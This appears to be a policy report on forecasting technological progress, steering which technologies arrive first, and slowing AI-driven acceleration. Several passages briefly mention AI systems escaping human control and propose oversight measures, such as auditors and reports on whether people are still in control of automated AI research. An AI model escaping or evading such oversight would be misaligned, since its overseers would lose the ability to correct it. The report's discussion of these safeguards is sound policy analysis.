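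Forethought also asks whether robots would run out of room before they could multiply this fast. It assumes they could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover a quarter of the planet to supply this, an area nearly as large as all its land. Growing from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion takes about 30 doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to a few hours.

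However, the steelworks and power plants that robots depend on already exist on a large scale. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and 5% of sunlight is about 500 times that. If industry grows in line with its energy use, it can double only nine more times before reaching that limit. On the same experience curve, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from one year to about six weeks.

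Binder's study of solar power gives a firmer idea of what physics allows. He designed a system of thin plastic panels that last only one year, with batteries and power lines. Counting the factories that make all this, the system could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder used an AI model to help work out the system's components. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for more such engineering studies and cites only this public example. Binder did not estimate how fast the robots and chips themselves could multiply, but he thinks their longer supply chains could limit growth more than energy does.

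## How far ahead technological change can be foreseen

Estimates of how quickly robots could multiply extrapolate from today's figures to conditions nobody has seen. Researchers have tested simpler forecasts by using only data from before a chosen past date, then comparing the forecasts with what happened next.

### Extending past trends

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting cost on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, made the best forecasts. Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, came close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast too badly for Nagy and colleagues to keep it in the final comparison,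 so a close fit to past data is weak evidence that a rule will forecast well.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 products and again found only a small advantage for Wright's law. The two laws give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did for most of these products. Lafond and colleagues also gave Wright's law some help by using actual production figures for the forecast years, which real forecasters don't have.

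The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up, for example because robots were building the factories. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative production of solar panels grew by about 32% a year and their cost fell by about 12% a year (both continuous rates, like k). If production started growing twice as fast, Moore's law would still predict that panels would cost 30% of today's price after ten years, while Wright's law would predict 9%. If production caused only half of the past fall in cost, as it seems to have done in American wartime factories, panels would cost about 16% of today's price. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such jumps in production to tell which law forecasts costs better after one.

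Other forecasting methods exist. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies that extrapolate trends, notes that forecasters have not agreed on which method is best.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The effects of shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually expensive silicon would leave solar panels on a higher path from then on. In the simplest version of their model,

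average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is the difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast cost and the actual cost. K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The term τ is there because every extra year brings another shock. The term τ²/m is there because a few noisy years give only a rough estimate of the trend's yearly rate, and any mistake in that rate adds up over the forecast.

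For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data, a trend of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead,

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 ≈ 13

typical error = 0.15 × √13 ≈ 0.54

The central forecast is that panels will cost e^(−1), or 37%, of the starting price. An error of 0.54 means a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7, in either direction, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the price will be between 21% and 63% of the starting price. With only five years of data and the same K, that range would widen to 16% to 84%.

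To test the theory, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with time as the formula predicts but were about twice as large. The main reason seems to be that shocks come in runs, so one bad year often follows another. Allowing for this widens the range in the solar example to between 18% and 76%. With the same correction, Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, compared with about 1% without it.

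Fast-improving technologies also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's data suggest a K of about 0.10 for a technology whose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and about 0.40 for one whose cost falls at 50% a year. With 33 years of data, a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4 for the slower technology and 4.2 for the faster one. But the faster one should become about 150 times cheaper over the decade, so forecasters can still be confident that its cost will fall a long way.

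Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes forecasting look easier than it is. They started with 66 and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 wouldn't have known to leave out nuclear power.

### Why self-improving AI would upset these forecasts

The formula works only if the trend and the size of the shocks stay the same. In the past they were stable enough that Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate with longer records, up to 16 years. Some trends did change suddenly, and the averages include the resulting errors. But if AI made improvement rates rise in many fields at once, past errors would be of little use for estimating future ones.

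Such a change could also go unnoticed for years. Suppose the rate at which solar panels get cheaper rises by one percentage point every year, from 10% to 20% after a decade. Panels would then cost 21% of the starting price instead of 37%. The difference is about the size of the typical error in the example above, so forecasters could not tell from the price of panels alone whether progress was accelerating or the industry had had a lucky decade.

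Even forecasters who knew that progress was accelerating would struggle to predict how far it would go. The table applies the earlier equation for a single field to a technology that initially improves at 40% a year, using two slightly different values of β.

| Time since the start | Improvement if β = −0.2 | Improvement if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.1-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 6 years | 13-fold | 22-fold |
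| 9 years | 105-fold | About 2,900-fold |

The two cases look almost the same after three years, and ordinary noise would hide the difference. After nine years, one technology is nearly 30 times better than the other. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the uncertainty can widen so quickly that the middle forecast is of little use for decisions. They suggest tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, which could reveal a change well before it shows up in the price of solar panels.

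### The record of experts

Experts' forecasts have often been less accurate than those from simple trend models. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts of energy technology costs against actual costs in 2019. The trend models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were for five of six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, though no forecast covered more than ten years ahead. All the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

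Experts also tend to be overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the true value often falls outside the range they considered likely. Experts can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts that for several decades put the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of the real figure.

Asking experts about a technology's characteristics rather than its future may improve forecasts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the records of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. When they tried this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83% to 100%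 of the actual costs. This fits the earlier finding that products with tightly connected parts are harder to improve.

Predicting which inventions will matter is harder than predicting the cost of one already on sale. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had yearly sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million. The magazine missed tablets, cloud computing and smartphones, and its closest prediction to smartphones was about viruses that infect mobile phones.

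Funk's test is harsh because he picked the missed technologies with hindsight and some predictions needed longer than a decade. The magazine's 2001 choices included natural language processing, the field that later produced chatbots. The field had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did better in 1967 with a list of 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. Funk cites a 2002 review by Richard Albright that judged more than 40% of the forecasts successful. Those about computers and communications were right about 80% of the time, far more often than those in other fields. They were probably more accurate because the cost of computing followed steady trends, which many other fields lack.

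### Forecasts for AI

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. An expert who underestimates benchmark results could still be right about AI's effects on medicine or construction, which depend on much more than test scores.

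Forecasts of when AI will reach some general level of ability are decades apart:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's median expert | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| FRI's median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | AI passes several tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
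| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | AI builds its own successor without human involvement | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |

These events differ, which explains part of the gap. FRI's definition is very demanding, while an AI that builds its successor might be poor at law or accounting. But Metaculus includes a physical task that FRI leaves out, and its date is still about 15 years earlier. The FRI dates are also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave about an 80% chance. Without that condition, the panel's midpoint would be later than 2050. Clark knows more than most forecasters about how Anthropic develops AI, but he has a stake in the company's success.

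A government that planned for only one of these dates could easily be 20 years early or late.

### A forecast that helped to come true

Chipmakers made the future of their industry more predictable by agreeing on a forecast and then working to meet it. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, began a roadmap that later became international and continued until 2016. Engineers from chipmakers, suppliers and universities set out how small transistors should become over roughly the next fifteen years, and which machines, materials and tests this would require. They marked a requirement in red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in mass production.

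The roadmap helped because many companies have to be ready at the same time. A new machine for printing chips takes years to develop, and a chipmaker can't use it without suitable chemicals and masks. With a shared schedule, each supplier could start early and expect the others to be ready. Chipmakers also felt pressure to keep to the schedule, since each assumed its rivals would. Some tried to get ahead of it, and in the late 1990s the time between generations of chips fell from about three years to two.

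Moore's law was partly a plan, so its long record partly reflects how well the semiconductor industry coordinated. But coordination couldn't overcome physical limits such as heat. In the 2001 edition of its roadmap, the industry projected clock speeds of nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, more than seven times the speed reached by 2004, when the trend ended.

This approach would be harder to copy in other fields. Chipmakers agreed on what counted as progress, and a fairly small number of companies could bring it about. Drug companies have no single measure of progress that applies to both a vaccine and a treatment for dementia, and they could not work out from a schedule which protein to target.

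### Foresight for steering

Governments cannot use cost forecasts to predict what a technology will do once millions of people use it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why they tend to learn this too late. People can change a technology easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

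Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from unsurfaced roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen suburbs built around driving, and by the time those existed, people could not get to work without a car.

The dilemma has exceptions. American public health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the United States did not ban it for cars until 1996. The government knew enough to act early and chose not to. Late action can also work. Chemicals used in fridges and spray cans were common worldwide by the time scientists found that they damaged the ozone layer, but countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and companies found substitutes.

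Collingridge thought some control was possible. He advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available.

Faster progress makes the dilemma worse because it leaves less time between the first signs of harm and widespread use. Suppose a parliament needs two years to pass a law. In that time, a technology whose performance doubles every two years will improve twofold, while one that doubles every three months will improve 256-fold. In the second case, the law may apply to a product that no longer resembles the one legislators studied.

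Warning time shrinks in the same way. If a system becomes dangerous when it is 100 times as capable as today's, a parliament has more than 13 years to act if capability doubles every two years, but about 20 months, less than it needs to pass a law, if capability doubles every three months.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the proposal did not cover general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT then appeared, and lawmakers had to add rules for these models before the act came into force in August 2024.

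Governments can partly avoid the need to predict dates by deciding in advance how they will respond to particular developments. A law could require extra safety tests once AI systems reach a certain score on a test of biological knowledge, whether that takes one year or ten. Lawmakers would still have to choose a good knowledge test, and companies would have to report the results.

### What has to happen before AI can help

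*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, considers what people should do now if AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast, while people still think and decide at their usual speed. The roughly three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to about 31 hours.

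MacAskill and Moorhouse expect problems that include AI systems escaping human control, new weapons of mass destruction, small groups using AI to seize power, competition for resources in space and the question of what rights digital minds should have. They think that concentrating on making AI safe and then asking it to solve the other problems would work for only some of them.

Some dangers could arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, AI might be able to design a virus before it can organise a country's defences against one. Some opportunities are also temporary. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows who will get there first, but a country with a clear lead has much less reason to agree.

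A decision can wait if nothing irreversible will happen before people have AI advice they can trust. For instance, detailed rules for settling other solar systems can probably wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start earlier on safeguards against a small group taking control of the most powerful AI. They also want people to develop AI tools that improve reasoning and decision-making, and want governments to start using them early.

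Some of this work might be much easier later, when millions of AI systems could draft treaties and study their likely effects. That is a good reason to postpone some of the research and drafting, but a weaker reason to postpone negotiations and elections, because people have to take part in them and need time to argue, build trust and change their minds.

Early preparation also faces Collingridge's dilemma. People who write rules for digital minds today may be making the same mistake as the commission that worried about dust, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. It is probably safer to start with measures that would help in many futures, such as giving agencies technical staff and the power to act quickly in an emergency.

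Others doubt that change will be so fast. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people and organisations will take decades to adopt AI, governments can deal with most problems as they appear, and preparing for an explosion could distract them from harm that AI already causes. But preparation can be worthwhile even if fast change is unlikely. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage in a fast transition is worth its cost if the chance of such a transition is above 2%.

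Officials who plan to rely on AI advice later need to know whether the advice is good. They can't simply test an AI adviser on past events, as Farmer and Lafond tested their formula, because the outcomes may have been in its training data. The adviser has to predict events that haven't happened yet, so a record of five-year forecasts takes at least five years to build, however fast the AI works.

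## Choosing which technologies come first

A funder who can't predict when a dangerous technology will arrive may still be able to have protection ready before it does. The idea is old. Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that more than 2,000 years ago, the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

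In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the modern version differential technological development, which means deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention because it would have to stop inventors everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe. He would instead discourage particular lines of research, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He would also speed up others, such as tools for monitoring disease outbreaks.

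Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for governments, companies and research funders. They suggest delaying technologies that increase a risk, while advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. Safety technologies, such as code locks on nuclear weapons, change the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the harm. Substitutes, such as solar panels that replace coal, do the same job with less risk.

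In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, calls for defensive technologies, with the added condition that they don't give central authorities more power, because those authorities can be dangerous themselves. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Buterin first set out his version of this approach in a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023).

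### Viruses, clean air and vaccines

AI that helps researchers design medicines might also help someone design a more contagious virus. Equipment that removes or kills germs in indoor air could limit the damage, and so could methods of producing a vaccine soon after scientists identify a new virus.

If each person infected with a virus passed it to three others within five days, a single case would lead to about 5 billion infections in 100 days, assuming nobody became immune or changed their behaviour. International health organisations want to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days, but that would be too late against this virus. If clean air halved transmission, the same case would lead to only about 10,000 infections by then. If 60% of people also wore masks and stayed at home when ill, and so passed on 60% fewer infections, each case would lead to 0.96 others on average (1.5 × (1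 − 0.6 × 0.6)), and the outbreak would die out even without a vaccine.

The halving is an assumption, and funders would need good evidence for it before they equipped millions of buildings. In 1941, during a measles epidemic near Philadelphia, children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught measles much less often than children in other classrooms. Later school trials found less benefit, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home.

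Funders also need to know how a dangerous virus is likely to spread, since disinfecting air does nothing against one that mosquitoes carry, and which defensive research would also help an attacker. Vaccine developers use DNA synthesis and predictions of how viral proteins behave, which would also be useful to someone designing a virus. Air disinfection has much less in common with virus design, so it is safer to speed up than vaccine development.

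The order in which technologies arrive also matters, and AI could change it without anyone choosing to, by speeding up some technologies more than others. Suppose that at today's pace designer viruses are 20 years away and clean air in most buildings is 15 years away, so protection comes first. If AI speeds up virus design tenfold but the installation of air-cleaning equipment only twofold, the viruses arrive in 2 years and clean air in 7.5, leaving people exposed for five and a half years.

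Buterin found a similar argument the most compelling criticism of his proposal. His critics say that if human-level AI is only three years away, there is no time to build all the defences, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technologies.

The dangers of some technologies are easier to foresee than others. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a map of future technologies that would show where the dangerous ones are. Sandberg thinks dangers are easiest to foresee when they come from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. But in the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces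 that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it in developing the stealth bomber.

### How prices, purchases and bans direct research

Companies mostly choose research projects by what they expect to sell. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has developed this since 1998 into a theory of directed technical change. In his theory, inventions that help a scarce input are valuable because what that input produces sells at a high price. Inventions that help a plentiful input are valuable because they have a larger market. With existing technology held fixed, the balance between the two effects is

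relative reward ∝ (X/H)^((σ−1)/σ)

X and H are the quantities of two inputs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The relative reward is what an invention that makes X more productive would earn compared with one that makes H more productive.

If AI labour becomes ten times as plentiful relative to nurses, the relative reward for improving AI labour rises about threefold when σ is 2, but falls to a tenth when σ is 0.5. In the second case, inventors have much more reason to work on tools for nurses, so markets would direct some research towards bottlenecks by themselves. They do this less well for protection against epidemics, because a school that cleans its air also protects many people who pay nothing for it.

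*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) cites estimates of how strongly inventors respond to prices. In one, a 10% rise in energy prices led to only 0.6% more patents for energy technology in the short run and 3.5% more in the long run. In another, a 10% rise in fuel prices led to 8% to 10% more patents for clean cars.

In a 2012 model of clean and dirty energy by Acemoglu and three colleagues, researchers tend to work on whichever technology is already ahead. If the two are good substitutes, a temporary tax on the dirty one and temporary subsidies for research on the clean one can be enough to redirect that work, because once the clean technology catches up, companies have their own reasons to keep developing it.

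Governments can also create a market by buying a product before it is cheap enough for anyone else. In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to about $2.30, and private customers bought most of the circuits.

Patents direct research towards products that a company can own and sell within about 20 years. A patent's term usually starts before clinical trials do, so a drug that needs a long trial has fewer years of protected sales. In 2015 Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that this discourages companies from testing treatments for early-stage cancer, because those trials take longer to show whether patients survive.

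Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the ban. Countries agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective, but he notes that they deter researchers and businesses, who usually work in the open, more than they deter criminals.

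### Solar panels

From 2000, German law guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price of electricity, for 20 years. By the mid-2010s these payments came to roughly €10 billion a year. Other countries also subsidised solar power, and China supported the factories that made the panels.

The subsidies paid mainly for production, which moved solar power down its experience curve. World solar capacity grew from roughly 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 in 2024, or about 11 doublings. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, the figure Sandberg gives, 11 doublings cut it by 91%. The actual fall was about 95%, from around $5 per watt to less than 30 cents. If capacity had doubled half as often, the same curve would have cut the price by about 71%.

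Research and cheaper materials, as well as the subsidies, helped bring down the cost of solar panels. But MIT News reports that Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik found that government policies to expand the market had played a critical role. The panels themselves improved most in the share of sunlight they converted into electricity.

Subsidies for installing solar panels have had less effect in some places. Jacob Bradt, an economist who modelled the Californian market, found that a state subsidy increased the use of solar power by only 4%. He also found that installers learned from one another's experience. A company that helps lower costs therefore shares the benefit with its competitors, so it has less reason to expand, and governments have a reason to pay for some of the expansion.

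### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol directed research by restricting the harmful product. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of ozone-destroying chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. They also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so companies had good reason to expect the limits to last.

Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts considered the best substitutes for CFCs. She compared these counts with those for molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. By this comparison, the agreement increased patents by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison molecules, gave increases of 135% and 180%. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade.

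Patents on substitutes rose gradually over several years. Dugoua argues that companies would have rushed to patent them in 1987 if, as some accounts of the protocol hold, they already had substitutes and were only waiting to sell them. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades without knowing whether they were toxic or how well they would work in each product.

An earlier US ban on CFCs in spray cans, which began in 1978, hardly changed research on the 14 molecules, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays at little cost. The 1987 limits also applied to fridges and air conditioners, for which companies had no easy replacement. Research then made the substitutes cheaper, which allowed governments to agree on a complete ban in the early 1990s.

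Many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Over a century, the most common one traps more than 1,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut the use of HFCs as well.

### When AI does the research

Human researchers need years of retraining to change fields, for example from chemistry to virology. A company could move thousands of AI researchers to another problem in a day by reassigning their computing power.

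The earlier equations roughly show how far this could bring a technology forward. If a field's growth rate is proportional to R × S^(−β), where R is research effort, then S^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. Extra research therefore moves the field ahead by however long that research would otherwise have taken. The table assumes that effort was already growing by 7% a year, as it did for chips.

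| Permanent change in research effort | Ahead of schedule after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Ten times as much | 19 years | 24 years | 33 years |

These figures don't depend on β, because a field in which progress is hard gains less from the extra research but would also have taken longer to make the same gain without it. The figures assume that every researcher has something useful to do and never has to wait. Ten times as many AI researchers might bring a vaccine design forward by years, but they wouldn't make electricians install air filters faster.

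Whoever controls the computing power decides which fields get it. An AI company will usually earn more from a weight-loss drug than from a vaccine against a virus that may never appear, and more still if its AI researchers improve its own models. A company that promises computing power to less profitable work may not keep its promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and according to press reports the team never received that much.

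Governments can use their own computers to direct AI research. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which gives AI researchers access to the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories. The government told the Department of Energy to choose at least 20 problems for them to work on, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and critical materials. This would shift some of the choice of technologies from companies to officials, who may favor commercial or military technologies over protective ones.

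### Money for defensive research

Several governments, companies and donors have recently put money into protective uses of AI or into making AI itself safer.

| Programme | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, from the US defence research agency DARPA | Final in August 2025 | $8.5 million in prizes in the final | AI that finds and repairs flaws in software |
| The Great Refactor, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a think tank | August 2025 | $100 million proposed | Using AI to rewrite old code in a safer programming language |
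| The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute | From July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | Keeping advanced AI under control |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks |
| Buterin's personal fund | January 2026 | About $45 million in cryptocurrency | Open and secure software, hardware and biotechnology |
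| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Up to $100 million in AI usage and $4 million in donations | Finding flaws in widely used software |

The amounts aren't directly comparable. The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is by far the largest, but the foundation hasn't said how much of it will go to protection. Anthropic's $100 million is mostly access to its own model, which probably costs the company less than the stated price. Most of the other sums are small compared with spending on making AI more capable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

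In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $150 on average, so defenders could afford to check a great deal of software. Attackers could use similar systems to search for flaws, so the benefit depends on defenders using them first and installing the repairs promptly.

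Governments have also moved money away from protection. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that included some of the fastest Covid vaccines to be developed. The department said mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections of the upper airways, while many vaccine researchers said the decision would leave the country less prepared for a pandemic.

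### Whether protective and dangerous uses can be separated

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. A missile shield, for example, looks defensive but might make a country more willing to attack first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer implants are obviously protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people consider serious risks.

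Funders can avoid some of these disputes by choosing narrower projects. It is hard to say whether biotechnology as a whole makes the world safer, but checking orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences clearly makes misuse harder. Sandberg notes that people often disagree about what a technology will do, but less often about what would make it safer. He expects technical fixes to work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem and people agree on how to measure success.

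A technology that seems clearly protective can still cause harm. Nielsen considers flame-retardant building materials an obvious example of a protective technology, but in 2013 governments agreed to phase out a flame retardant widely used in insulation because it is toxic and builds up in living things. Nielsen recommends that independent reviewers regularly reassess judgements about which technologies are protective, and funders could stop paying for a project when its risks begin to outweigh its benefits.

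### Whether everything will be invented anyway

Steering would seem pointless if people will eventually invent everything possible. Bostrom has called a version of this claim the technology completion conjecture. It states that as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that any possible technology could give them.

He replies that the order would still matter. Suppose a dangerous technology brings a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year without protection. The total risk is 18% if protection arrives ten years later and 6% if it arrives three years later, although people end up with the same two technologies either way. In Sandberg's historical example, vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and far fewer people in the Americas might then have died of diseases from Europe.

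Bostrom accepts that this reply has a limit. If the protective technology is much harder to develop than the dangerous one, or if attackers keep an advantage even once both are mature, changing the order only delays the danger.

### Whether the choosers will choose well

Governments and companies may support the wrong technology, or support a good one in a way that crowds out better ones. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that Chinese subsidies made solar panels much cheaper but undermined promising alternatives to the standard design. The switch to HFCs was also a mistake for the climate. AI could make such mistakes larger, since a single decision about computing power could redirect more research than any funding agency controls today.

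Patents, existing subsidies and the wealth of potential customers already influence what companies study, so leaving the choice to the market doesn't avoid the problem. Governments can reduce the damage from their mistakes by rewarding a result instead of choosing a method. For example, a health agency could offer to pay for any equipment that cuts infections in schools by half, whether it uses filters, ultraviolet light or a method not yet invented.

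Having many funders also helps. Sandberg points out that a useful protective project needs only one of them to recognise its value. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 20% chance of backing the project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. But having many funders also makes it more likely that someone will back a dangerous project, even if most would wisely leave it alone.

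## Controlling the pace of change

Funders who choose among technologies may misjudge which ones are dangerous. Governments and companies can also slow progress more generally, to give laws, tests and defences time to catch up. The effect depends largely on which step they slow, because limiting AI research may hardly affect how quickly existing AI spreads to medicine or manufacturing.

### Where pace could be controlled

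| Point of control | Who controls it | Effect on AI itself | Effect on other technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of computing | Chip makers, data centre owners, governments that restrict exports | Slows training and experiments | Slows them too, because scientists and businesses run AI on the same chips |
| AI research inside companies | AI labs and any government able to inspect them | Slows it directly | Little at first, more once fields have made full use of existing models |
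| Release of new models | AI labs, or governments with power to block a release | Little, if the lab keeps using the model for its own research | Slows them directly |
| Testing and licensing of products | Medicines agencies, aviation authorities, building inspectors | Almost none | Slows one field at a time |

A government that wanted to slow AI research but not drug discovery would have to control how companies use their chips, because cutting the chip supply would slow both. Limits on research inside AI labs would slow AI research with less effect on drug discovery. Hospitals and factories could still spend years learning to use existing models.

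Withholding a model from the public would delay its use in other fields while the lab's own AI kept improving, and outsiders would have less warning of what that AI could do. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back.

### Reporting, speed limits and emergency plans

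In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose controls on AI research itself. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

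They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI matches human experts at the work. On their central assumptions about the feedback loop, each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. As with Forethought's estimate, though, the evidence is also consistent with progress slowing down.

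Companies would report several kinds of information to governments and outside auditors:

| What companies would report | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| How research spending divides among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers | How strong the feedback loop is |
| How much chips, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back | Whether an acceleration could continue |
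| The share of research contributions that AI makes, and how fast algorithms become more efficient | Whether an acceleration has begun |
| How the company decides to use new models internally, AI's role in major research decisions, and any incidents | Whether people are still in control |

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lacks the spending figures. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

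One limit the paper proposes is a cap on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, calls this a "speed limit". The paper doesn't suggest a number. Suppose a regulator allowed one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace in the paper's example. Nine doublings would then take about 40 months instead of 17. After 17 months, software would be about 14 times better than at the start, instead of about 500 times. A company that reached the limit early would have to wait before training or using a better model, and could spend the time testing the one it had. If the feedback loop turned out to be weak, companies would rarely reach the limit, so it would do little to slow them.

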